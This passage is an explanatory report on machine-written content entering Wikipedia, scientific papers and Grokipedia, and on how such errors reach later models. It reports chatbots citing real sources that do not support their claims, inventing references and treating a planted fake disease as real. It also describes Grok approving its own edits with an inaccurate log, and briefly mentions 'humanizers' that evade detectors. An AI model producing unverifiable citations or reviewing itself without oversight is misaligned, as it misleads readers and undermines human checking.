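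In *"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles*, Bayer raised several objections in the Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-produced newspaper. The older articles had been through years of editing that the new ones had not. The researchers had also extracted the text of the two sets with different software, and small formatting differences can affect a detector's score. Brooks and colleagues had noted that heavily edited older articles tended to get slightly higher AI scores, and argued that their estimate was therefore cautious. Bayer thought a detector deserved more suspicion if its AI score rose when people edited a text. False alarms are unlikely to explain the whole increase, given the overlap between the tools, but they could explain some of it if a formatting difference skewed both tools' scores.

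Bayer also complained that the study didn't report how many flagged articles had survived. Most of the 45 carried a warning from a moderator or bot, such as a note about missing sources, and editors had deleted some. A count of articles at creation is therefore a poor measure of what readers eventually find.

Huang and colleagues counted words in existing articles instead of using detectors. They had GPT-4o mini revise sentences from the January 2022 versions of some of Wikipedia's best-rated articles, and recorded how much the frequency of each word changed. Then they looked for the same changes in real articles. Suppose that revision by the model raises "crucial" from 100 to 150 uses per million words, and that in real articles it has risen from 100 to 101. The real change is one-fiftieth of what full revision would cause, which puts the model's influence at 2%. Huang and colleagues combined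 the results for many common words, giving more weight to those with larger expected changes, and subtracted the trend from before ChatGPT. They estimated that the influence had reached about 1% in certain subject categories by the start of 2025.

This method can detect a model's influence on old articles as well as new ones, but its results depended on which words the researchers used. It also can't distinguish a model's sentence from one by a person who has picked up a chatbot's vocabulary. Changes in style did not fully fit model influence as an explanation, because the model's revisions used the passive voice less but real articles did not follow that trend.

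The highest estimate is more recent and comes from Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, whose volunteers find and repair machine-written articles. In an interview that IEEE Spectrum published on October 21, 2026, Lebleu said that Pangram flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025, and 15% to 16% in early 2026. With the error rates from the example above, the true shares would be about 24% and 18%, but Pangram's detection rate on Wikipedia is unknown.

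Lebleu's numbers come from a different detector and include drafts, so they don't establish a fourfold rise since 2024. The fall in early 2026 is also hard to interpret. People may have pasted in less chatbot text, or they may have used newer models and "humanizers" (tools that disguise machine-written text), whose output Pangram is more likely to miss.

On the web as a whole, machine-written text is about as common as in those new pages and drafts. Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors on 5.1 million pages sampled from a public web archive and corrected the results for the detectors' error rates. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. Their estimate was 11.6% for the few hundred most central websites, a group that includes Wikimedia's, and they gave no separate figure for Wikipedia.

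### New pages, all text and text that people read

Even if a fifth of new pages are machine-written, the machine-written share of the whole encyclopedia is much smaller. If an encyclopedia grows by 3% in a year, a fifth of the new articles are machine-written, and editors delete none of them, those machine-written articles make up about 0.6% of the total at the end of the year. The real share is probably lower, because editors delete some articles and many drafts never become articles. However, counts of new pages don't include machine-written paragraphs that people paste into old ones.

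None of these estimates weights articles by page views, so they don't measure how much of the text people read is machine-written. New articles on obscure subjects may get only a few readers a day, as most of the long-lived hoaxes did. If machine-written text is concentrated in such articles, readers will encounter it less often than its share of all text suggests.

The machine-written share of new pages and drafts determines how much work reviewers face. The share of all text matters more for pretraining, because a developer who trains on a Wikipedia dump normally includes unread articles along with popular ones. In retrieval, how often machine-written text is used depends on what people ask about, and a machine-written article may be the only good match for a question about an obscure village.

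Some language editions also contain many automatically generated articles that don't come from language models. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), bots and other automatic methods produced more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and a single user generated over a million in Egyptian Arabic. The practice goes back to Wikipedia's first bot, which wrote articles from US census results.

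### The Wiki Education audit

The most detailed evidence on accuracy comes from Wiki Education, whose programs bring in about 19% of new active editors on the English Wikipedia. In the first half of 2025, its staff noticed more and more student text with the marks of a chatbot, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. Other editors can fix the style of an accurate article. But to find out whether the text was accurate, Sage Ross, the chief technology officer, ran all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022 through Pangram.

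Pangram flagged 178 of the articles, or 5.8%, as machine-written. None predated ChatGPT's release, and the flagged share rose each term. About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles against their sources, and its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports the results.

Only 7% of the articles, about a dozen, cited sources that didn't exist, fewer than the reviewers had expected. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that they cited real sources that looked relevant but didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault. Wiki Education's staff moved some of the articles back to students' draft pages, cut others down to stubs and proposed the worst for deletion. Other editors objected to several of those deletions, even though the articles were full of invented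 content. The cleanup took far more time than the students had probably spent writing.

This audit probably produced few false alarms. Princeton researchers and others later ran student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's release through Pangram, which correctly labeled all of them human. It did make mistakes on bibliographies and outlines, which contain little ordinary prose. Pangram's maker gave Wiki Education free access, but the test on old edits doesn't depend on the company's claims.

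Results on other kinds of writing are less clear. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labeled as AI. GPTZero labeled 108 of those 500 as human, and 10 of the other 500 as AI. Either Pangram flags too much or GPTZero misses more, and the comparison doesn't show which. Wiki Education treats a flag from Pangram as a reason to check the sources, and says it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

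A more important gap in the audit is that Wiki Education did not report the same check on articles that Pangram had classified as human-written. Students also misread sources and misplace footnotes, so some of the failures might have occurred without a chatbot. A claim that fails verification may still be true, since a chatbot may give the correct year but cite a book that doesn't mention it. The audit therefore shows that most of the flagged articles did not meet Wikipedia's standard, but not how many of their statements were wrong.

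### Why real sources hide more errors

An editor can fairly easily catch a citation to a book that doesn't exist by searching a library catalog. If the search finds nothing, the editor has good grounds for deleting the citation. Software can do much of this work by checking links and catalog numbers.

When a cited book exists, an editor checking a claim has to find the book and read enough of it to be confident that the claim isn't there. The book may be out of print or in another language, and the cited page may be wrong even if the claim is right. At ten minutes per footnote, an article with thirty footnotes takes five hours to check. Few volunteers will do that for a stranger's article that looks fine. Wiki Education found that most of the edits it later removed had looked acceptable at first.

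The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, relays an example from WikiProject AI Cleanup. A machine-written passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited German and French works that existed but were off the subject, and the French one was about a different organism. An English-speaking editor who checked only that the works existed would have found nothing wrong.

### Have newer models fixed it?

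Newer models seem to invent less, as Wales acknowledged, but the mismatch between claims and sources that Ross described at the September 2026 panel remains common. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, told the same Wiki Education panel that every text Pangram had flagged contained some failure of verifiability. He added that chatbots tend to use free online sources rather than authoritative books and scholarship behind paywalls. That could partly explain the mismatch, if a model gets a fact from one source and cites whatever other source it can find.

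Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), published six months after the audit results, still calls verifiability a central concern. By then, Pangram was flagging just over 10% of the content from Wiki Education's student program. That share had fallen from a peak in spring 2025, after Wiki Education began warning participants about chatbot text. Wiki Education did not repeat the full audit, and none of these accounts gives a failure rate for each model. The best models of late 2026 may do considerably better than the ones students used in 2024, especially if they search for and read their sources before writing. A new audit that recorded which model was used would be better evidence on this than further testimony.

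### Errors from translation

A case involving the Open Knowledge Association (OKA) shows that AI-assisted translation can introduce the same faults as AI drafting, although translation ought to be safer because the original article already supplies the facts and footnotes. Translation is one of the few uses of AI that the English Wikipedia still allowed after its March 2026 guideline against adding chatbot text.

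OKA is a nonprofit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* reports that OKA relied mostly on inexpensive contractors in the Global South. In one job posting, OKA offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, which leaves a full-time translator two to eight hours per article. OKA said it had published more than 1,500 articles.

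Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list and found errors, which makes it less likely that critics had picked only the worst examples. Some translations had different sources from the originals or contained extra sentences with no source. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs that cited sources on unrelated subjects. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family cited a page of a book for the family's origins, but that page didn't mention the family. Lebleu didn't publish an error rate, so it is unclear how many of the 1,500 articles have such faults.

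OKA did ask for human review. Its instructions for improving an article's opening section told translators to paste it into Gemini or ChatGPT, accept only changes that kept the meaning, and check any new content. Editors found that many translators had poor English and apparently did not read through their work. Requiring human review achieves little if the reviewer lacks the time or language skills to do it.

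Wikipedia's editors decided to block any OKA translator who received four warnings for failed verification within six months and then made the same mistake again, rather than ban the whole project. Other editors may delete a blocked translator's work unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. Jonathan Zimmermann, OKA's founder, acknowledged that errors occur but told 404 Media that translators are paid by the hour and have no fixed quota. Zimmermann said some of the worst cases came from people who produced unusually many articles for the hours they worked. OKA has since added a second language model that compares each translation with the original, to supplement human review. This could catch added paragraphs and swapped footnotes, but not errors already in the original.

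### Machine drafts that compare well with human ones

Some machine-written articles are good. Bayer mentions a language-model system whose articles about genes had fewer unsupported references than those by human Wikipedia editors. Huang and colleagues note that comparisons of machine-written and human Wikipedia articles have reached different conclusions. Brooks and colleagues found that some of the articles both detectors flagged were well structured and had good citations. Their creators seemed to know a narrow subject, such as types of fungi, and to have used a model to help write about it.

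One likely reason for the disagreement is how much information the model is given. In *WETBench*, Quaremba and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to write paragraphs matching existing Wikipedia paragraphs, and scored how well the facts in each pair agreed, with 1 as full agreement. Given only the article and section titles, the model scored 0.06 in English. Adding a list of questions for the paragraph to answer raised the score to 0.25, and adding passages from a web search raised it to 0.38. The first score is low partly because a model given only titles can't know which facts the original paragraph covered. The rise from 0.25 to 0.38 is better evidence that sources help, since the model had the same questions in both cases.

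The gene result is a favorable case, because a system designed for one well-documented field has an easier job than a general chatbot responding to a student's essay title. But it also shows that human editors write references that fail, so a fair test of machine-written text has to check human-written and machine-written articles in the same way.

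## Which machine-made errors are documented as having entered the record?

A footnote that fails verification is an error on one page. It completes the loop only if somebody copies it and a later model repeats it, and investigators have rarely traced a single error that far. The four closest cases are a nonsense phrase in scientific papers, an invented eye disease, thousands of French references to machine-written news sites, and Wikipedia editions in languages with few speakers. All four have good evidence for part of the loop, but none has it for every step.

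### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

In November 2022, a Russian chemist who writes under a pseudonym commented on a wastewater study on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers. The study mentioned "vegetative electron microscopy". Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to image surfaces with a beam of electrons, but there is no vegetative kind. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, searched for the phrase and found it in several others. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site about problems in scientific publishing, reported that most of them had authors from Iran. By April 2025, the phrase was in 22 papers, according to *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025).

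The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have arisen twice, from unrelated mistakes. The first involved two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*, which printed its text in two columns. In one of them, "vegetative" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. The software that digitized the papers apparently read across the gap and joined the words.

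The second mistake was in translation. In Farsi, the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Snoswell and colleagues found two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, that used the phrase in English captions and abstracts. The publisher MDPI later corrected the phrase in another affected paper to "scanning electron microscopy", which supports this explanation.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving several of them snippets of the original papers to continue. A model that has never seen the bad scan should continue with something sensible. GPT-3, from 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most probable continuations all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as probable as the next prediction. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also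 made the error.

These results are good evidence that the models learned the phrase in training, but its source is less certain. Snoswell and colleagues compared what developers had disclosed about their training data and concluded that the web archive Common Crawl was the most likely source. According to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, they could do this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3. But GPT-3 also has more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, and larger models memorize more rare text, so Common Crawl may not fully explain why only GPT-3 reproduced the phrase.

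The evidence is weakest on whether models put the phrase into papers. Magazinov suggested that a model learned it from the scan and that authors then published the model's text. The Queensland team tested only the first half of this theory, though Freethink wrote that the team had "seemingly proven" it. A model that completes a passage from the 1950s with the phrase won't necessarily produce it for someone writing about wastewater.

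Translation explains the pattern of papers at least as well. The first two came out before GPT-3 existed. A chatbot would suggest the phrase to authors anywhere, but most of the papers had authors from Iran, and a single dot in Farsi accounts for the mistake. Paper mills, which sell authorship of fake or worthless papers, could then have spread the phrase by reusing text. Nicholas Wise, who investigates such papers at the University of Cambridge, matched the wastewater study to a Farsi advertisement offering authorship. Snoswell and colleagues note that the phrase became more common in the 2020s. Models may well have contributed, but the evidence doesn't tie any particular paper to one.

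Publishers handled the error inconsistently. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater study in 2024, mainly over wider concerns such as compromised peer review. Elsevier at first defended a paper that claimed to have used the method on bacterial cellulose made from date syrup. The journal's editor-in-chief accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although bacterial cellulose is not a vegetative structure. Elsevier later corrected the paper.

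The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac has added the phrase to his Problematic Paper Screener, a program that searches 130 million articles every week for known signs of fraud. The screener can now find the phrase in new papers, but it can't find phrases that nobody has noticed yet.

Developers could delete every training document that contains the phrase, but that would also remove the articles explaining that it is nonsense. Those articles may be the better remedy, because a newer model can learn from them. Snoswell and colleagues, who call such errors "digital fossils", suggested that this one might be permanent. But the newest models they tested are now well out of date, so their results don't show whether current models still make the error.

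### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented a disease called bixonimania to show students how language models take in information. It supposedly caused sore eyes and discolored eyelids in people exposed to too much blue light from screens. Because a person made up the disease deliberately, the case tests only what happens once a false claim is online.

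Osmanovic Thunström's team published two blog posts, the first in mid-March 2024, and then two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström described the clues the team left for human readers. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and neither his university nor its city exists. The team also thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for letting them use a lab, and wrote in the methods section that they had made up the entire paper, including its 50 patients.

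In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested ordinary explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned heavy screen use.

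Osmanovic Thunström explains the experiment mainly in terms of training on Common Crawl, but the dates suggest that the first answers came from web searches. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn't Exist* dates Copilot's answer to April 13, 2024, four weeks after the first blog post and about two weeks before the first preprint. Four weeks is far too short for pretraining, but Copilot could search the web, so if the date is right, its answer probably came from the blog posts. A search for a newly invented word can return only the pages its inventor has planted, so Copilot would have found nothing to contradict them.

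The invented disease appeared in a medical journal that November. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with darkened skin around the eyes at a hospital in northern India. The average screen time patients reported rose with severity, from 3.1 hours in mild cases to 6.6 in severe ones. In discussing the effects of screens, Banchhor and colleagues called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked it to blue light, which fit their screen-time finding, and cited one of the preprints.

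It is not clear how the researchers found the preprint. A chatbot may have suggested it, or it may have turned up in an ordinary web search. Nobody involved in writing or reviewing the article seems to have read the preprint closely, even though its title, which the journal printed in its reference list, ends with the words "an RCT with an r-BS design".

The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the article on March 30, 2026, 16 months after publishing it. According to its notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), the editors lost confidence in the accuracy or provenance of the work because it contained three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The notice appears under the researchers' names, but they disagreed with the decision. Peer review and ordinary reading had not caught the error. *Cureus* acted after the journal *Nature* contacted it while preparing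 a story about the experiment, according to Futurism.

Osmanovic Thunström also says that the *Cureus* article made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This would be similar to citogenesis, with chatbots in place of the encyclopedia. Her claim is plausible, but she gave no before-and-after measurements in the interview. Companies were also replacing their models throughout that period, which could explain any change in the answers.

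Chatbots' answers remained inconsistent for two years. In March 2026, ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* as probably a made-up or pseudoscientific label, but a few days later described it as real. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information.

The preprint server has since taken both papers down. Wikipedia now has a page describing bixonimania as a fake disease, and a chatbot that searches for the name will also find many news stories about the hoax, which is more publicity than most false claims will get.

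### Invented references that gather citations

The bixonimania preprint was a real document about a made-up disease. Chatbots also cite papers that don't exist. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who investigates scientific misconduct, warned about this in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing*.

An invented reference gathers citations when a second author copies it from the first author's list without looking for the work. Citation indexes can make this easier. Google Scholar, for example, builds some entries from reference lists alone, so it can show a citation count for a work it has never found. Authors may also repeat an invented reference independently, because two people who ask the same model about the same subject may get the same plausible combination of names, title and journal.

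It is much less clear how often this happens. Andrew Gray, a librarian at University College London, searched scientific papers for words that chatbots overuse, such as "intricate" and "commendable", and estimated that chatbots had been used in at least 60,000 papers, slightly more than 1% of the total. *Scientific slop* (2026) cites work in which integrity specialists found hundreds of articles with signs of undisclosed AI use. Both figures cover AI use in general, so neither counts invented references or the subset that other authors later cited.

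According to the same paper, some publishers removed telltale AI phrases from articles without issuing a correction notice. These phrases give readers a reason to check the rest of the article, so removing them without correcting the reference list makes any invented references harder to find.

*Scientific slop* also contrasts science with law, where lawyers can usually detect an invented court case by checking a closed index of real ones. Scientists have catalogs of publications but no complete index of true findings, so they can catch an invented reference by looking it up, but not an invented link between a gene variant and a disease.

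*LLMs are metaphor machines* (2026) warns against "drive-by citations", in which each sentence ends with a citation but the writer never explains how the source supports it. Academics in some fields wrote this way before chatbots. The habit makes it less likely that anyone will look up a reference, and it makes invented references easy to pass on because a reader can't tell whether the writer opened the source.

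### Machine-written news sites in French Wikipedia

In the Corrow example, a conscientious editor replaced a weak footnote with a newspaper article. An editor of French Wikipedia looking for a better source may now find a site that only resembles a newspaper.

Next, a French technology news outlet, keeps a list of about 20,000 French-language news sites that it considers largely machine-written. French Wikipedia contains more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, according to *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) in LaLIST, a bulletin for researchers published by the French research agency CNRS. That is about one reference for every 80 of the edition's more than 2.5 million articles.

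Next's staff classify the sites by eye, according to *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), an article by Next's newsroom and Wikimédia France, the association that supports Wikipedia in France. Next also offers a free browser extension that warns people when they open a listed site and lets them report others. Users have sent in more than 5,000 reports. A person looking at a whole site can notice signs a text classifier would miss, such as an implausible number of articles under one byline, but judging by eye is harder to repeat than a test with known error rates.

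In 2025, Next gave Wikipedia's editors a first list of just over 800 sites that it had flagged as machine-written and that Wikipedia articles already cited. The editors examined the sites and found no false positives, but knowing that Next had flagged them all may have influenced their judgment. The check also can't show how many machine-written sites Next has missed.

Next's list grew from 1,000 sites in January 2025 to nearly 20,000 in November 2026. The number of such sites must have grown, but perhaps not twentyfold, because Next was also looking harder and receiving more reports. Their audience has certainly grown. Médiamétrie, which measures French media audiences, found that 25% of the population visited the 250 most popular of these sites in October 2025, and nearly 40% in April 2026. Those visitors presumably include editors.

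A claim can cite one of these sites and still be true. French editors discussed the first list under a heading about AI and plagiarism in Wikipedia's sources, and a plagiarized news story can be accurate. Some references may date from before a site's owner began using a model. Next argues only that people have probably not reviewed most of the text, so it may contain facts that a model invented. The count of 30,000 therefore measures how much of the encyclopedia relies on unreliable sources, and the number of errors is still unknown.

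A random sample would give a fair estimate of the number of false claims. If editors checked 300 of the references against independent sources and found 15 false claims (5%), that would imply about 1,500 among the 30,000, with a margin of error from roughly 900 to 2,400. The editors could also compare dates to look for citogenesis.

Wikipedia has cited many machine-written pages as sources, which is step 5 of the Corrow example. Neither Truong nor LaLIST traces a particular false claim from a model to one of these sites, into Wikipedia and on to a later model. Tracing one may soon become harder, because volunteers are removing references to 31 of the sites in December 2026, one site a day.

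### Wikipedia editions in small languages

The errors described so far are false claims or meaningless terms in otherwise readable text. In a small language edition, machine translation can also get the language itself wrong, which an accurate footnote doesn't fix.

In 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee, the volunteers who decide whether to open or close editions, agreed to close the Wikipedia in Greenlandic, an official language with about 60,000 speakers. Their decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, says that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades and that most articles were short or unintelligible. Contributors had used experimental Greenlandic translation programs and, more recently, AI tools such as Google Translate. These tools often produced nonsense, which the committee feared would misrepresent the language.

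In 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written virtually all of the articles on Greenlandic Wikipedia. The facts could be as bad as the grammar, and one article gave Canada's population as 41. Almost any Greenlandic speaker would have noticed that error, but hardly any of the editors spoke the language. The removal rate *d* in the earlier model of the stock of errors was therefore close to zero.

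Editions in other languages have the same problem. Volunteers working on four African languages told MIT Technology Review that between 40% and 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated portions. The African figures are the impressions of a few volunteers, but the volunteers can read the languages, which most AI detectors can't handle.

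These pages matter more for training than their small readership suggests, because some languages have little other text online. Suppose a language has 2 million words online, half of them in Wikipedia, and half of the Wikipedia text is uncorrected machine translation. Then a quarter of the text a developer can collect in that language is machine output. For a language with 10 billion words online, the same 500,000 words would be 0.005% of the total.

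How developers build translation systems could make this worse. A system learns partly from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages, which developers use software to find in large collections of text. Two articles by different people on the same subject rarely match sentence for sentence, but a machine-translated article matches its original almost perfectly, so the software is likely to prefer it. The next system then learns from an earlier system's mistakes as if they were good translations.

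There is direct evidence that machine translation filled much of the Greenlandic edition, but its effect on later translation systems is an inference from how developers train them. A system with so little text to learn from would translate Greenlandic badly anyway. To separate the two causes, a developer would have to train the same system with and without the suspect pages, then ask Greenlandic speakers to compare the translations.

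Small Wikipedia editions had large amounts of automatically generated text long before language models. The best-known source is Lsjbot, a bot that the Swedish academic Sverker Johansson ran mainly in the 2010s. It created millions of articles in Swedish and in two languages of the Philippines, Cebuano and Waray, mostly about species and places. Largely because of Lsjbot, the Cebuano edition has about six million articles, more than the German or French editions, although very few people edit it.

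Johansson wrote sentence templates for Lsjbot, which filled the gaps with names and numbers from databases and did not use a language model. For a river, it might insert the name, province and coordinates into the same few sentences it used for every other river. Its factual errors therefore came mostly from the databases. GeoNames, a free database of places, lists some places twice and puts others in the wrong location, and the bot turned those entries into articles.

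Errors in articles that bots build from databases and templates are easier to repair than errors in machine translations. An editor can trace a wrong location to its database entry, and a program can correct every article that used it. If a template contains a grammatical mistake, correcting the template and rerunning the bot fixes it everywhere. Machine translation makes different mistakes from sentence to sentence, so someone who speaks the language has to read every page.

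Lsjbot's articles are still poor training text. Thousands of them repeat the same few Cebuano sentences with different names, so a model trained on them learns very little about how people use the language. But a template by a competent writer at least provides correct sentences, which the Greenlandic pages often did not.

Closing an edition prevents people from adding more bad text to it, but the earlier text remains in dumps that developers have already downloaded and in the translation systems they trained on them.

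The table shows the extent of the evidence in each of the four cases. "Shown" means somebody documented the step directly, and "inferred" means it is only a likely explanation.

| Case | Origin of the error | Entry into a reference work | Citation or reuse elsewhere | Appearance in a later model | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Misread columns and a Farsi translation error (both likely) | None documented as a genuine method | Shown: 22 papers by April 2025; a model's role in them is inferred | Shown for GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5; the route through Common Crawl is inferred | One retraction and at least two corrections; effect on current models unknown |
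| Bixonimania | Researchers planted it in 2024 | Only as a known fake | Shown: a *Cureus* article in November 2024 | Shown in chatbot answers, at first probably through retrieval; the effect of the *Cureus* article is inferred | Preprints taken down; article retracted in March 2026 |
| News sites in French Wikipedia | Sites that Next judged by eye to be largely machine-written; number of false claims unknown | Shown: over 30,000 references to 2,187 sites | Not traced | Not traced | Volunteers began removing references in December 2026 |
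| Greenlandic Wikipedia | Machine translation, shown | Shown: much of the edition | Not traced | Inferred from how developers train translation systems | Edition closed; older dumps remain |

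## What happens when a model writes the whole encyclopedia?

Volunteers can remove machine-written text from Wikipedia once they find it. On Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, a language model both writes and corrects the articles. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles written by its model Grok.

Musk calls Wikipedia "Wokepedia" and wants to replace it with "an open source, comprehensive collection of all knowledge" (Michigan Public, 2025). Grokipedia is meant to find errors, missing context and partial truths in public sources and correct them automatically, according to The Public's *ChatGPT has started quoting Musk's Grokipedia*. His complaint about bias has some support in research cited by *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), which found that Wikipedia tends, mildly to moderately, to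 associate right-of-center public figures with more negative sentiment than left-of-center ones.

Critics object to Musk's control as well as to the content. Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, calls Grokipedia "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project" in CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

### How Grok writes and corrects articles

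Grok started from Wikipedia, whose license allows copying. The journalist Bill Adair (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that Musk said programmers had told the model to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". DiResta and Robertson (2026) note in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that by August 2026, Grokipedia's home page gave a total of over 6 million articles.

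Readers can't edit the articles, but they can submit corrections through a form. Grok approves or rejects each one, and every article has a public log of these decisions. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University found that the median decision took about three minutes in the first few months. By February 2026, more than three-quarters of the suggestions came from Grok itself. It approved two-thirds of its own and 70% of those from people, so it doesn't approve everything. But if Grok has learned a wrong date, it may make the same mistake when it writes the article, checks it and considers a correction.

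Around April 24, 2026, the whole process stopped without an announcement. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions from the next three months and 13,002 suggestions still waiting. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date, and none of the articles had changed. For example, SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June, but Grok did not add this to the company's article. In the earlier model of the stock of errors, this would be a removal rate *d* of zero for about five months.

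Grokipedia's updates resumed in late September. On October 1, the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) that version 0.3 has a redesigned page for following edits live.

The log has also been an unreliable record of past edits. Grok apparently rewrote much of the encyclopedia on March 14, and many earlier suggestions then pointed to passages that no longer existed. The software changed the status of these suggestions from approved to rejected. In the article on the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten edits from launch week were later listed as rejected, although the article seemed to include them.

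### How much comes from Wikipedia

In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 articles, nearly all of Grokipedia, within days of its launch and compared them with Wikipedia articles of the same title. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise but did this research independently. Of the Grokipedia articles, 56% carried a notice that Grok had adapted the text from Wikipedia.

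To measure overlap, the researchers cut each article into short passages and used a small model to turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then scored how closely the lists matched, with 1 as the maximum. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90 and the others 0.77. Even unrelated encyclopedia articles get fairly high scores, so 0.77 doesn't mean that Grok copied 77% of the words. Law (2026) made a similar comparison of 10,000 pairs in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, written for Ahrefs, which sells data on web searches. Matching articles averaged 0.79, and Grokipedia articles paired with random Wikipedia articles averaged about 0.62.

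Grok also copied text without acknowledging it. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India had no attribution notice, but it repeated Wikipedia's sentences word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". A reader who checks a date in both encyclopedias may therefore be relying on a single source.

At launch, Grok had more often rewritten Wikipedia's highest-rated articles, while the weaker ones were much more likely to have the notice and to remain close to the original. If Grok's main contribution were to fill gaps, one would expect it to have rewritten mostly short, neglected articles instead. Of 2,056 articles on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93% had no notice.

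Grokipedia has changed since then. The average length of the 1,394 articles about politicians that Vlahos and colleagues examined fell from about 15,500 words in the first version to 6,500 in version 0.2. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025; revised October 2026) says that recent versions seem to rely less directly on Wikipedia's text. It also summarizes a large comparison by Mohammadi and Yasseri, who found that about a third of Grokipedia's entries closely resembled Wikipedia's and that Grok had substantially rewritten the rest.

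### What Grokipedia cites

Triedman and Mantzarlis rated the sources using a list on which Wikipedia's editors record their judgments of frequently discussed sources. They also used scores from 0 to 1 that outside researchers had compiled from expert ratings of news sites.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors call "generally reliable" | 12.7% | 7.7% |
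| Citations to sources they call "generally unreliable" | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites with outside scores of 0.6 or higher | 27.4% | 21.3% |

Wikipedia should do well on its own editors' list, so the outside scores are a fairer test. Wikipedia also does better on those, but by a smaller margin. The blacklist row exaggerates the difference, because Grokipedia has nearly twice as many citations and so more chances to include a blacklisted one. Most citations in both encyclopedias have neither kind of rating.

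Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* reported 2.6 million Grokipedia citations to sites that Wikipedia's editors have rated unreliable, blacklisted or deprecated, about 6% of the total according to DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*. These citations matter more for the encyclopedia as a whole than the 42 to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront that press coverage emphasized.

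In September 2026, Mehdizadeh and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles on heavily edited subjects, with nearly 600,000 citations. A smaller share of Grokipedia's citations were to academic and journalistic sources, and a larger share were to users' posts, advocacy groups and think tanks. This partly conflicts with the earlier study, in which 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. The difference may arise because Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each cited work rather than the website hosting it. Their sample was also much smaller, and Grokipedia had changed in the meantime.

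Neither study checked whether the sources supported the claims, which was the main fault that Wiki Education found in its students' machine-written articles.

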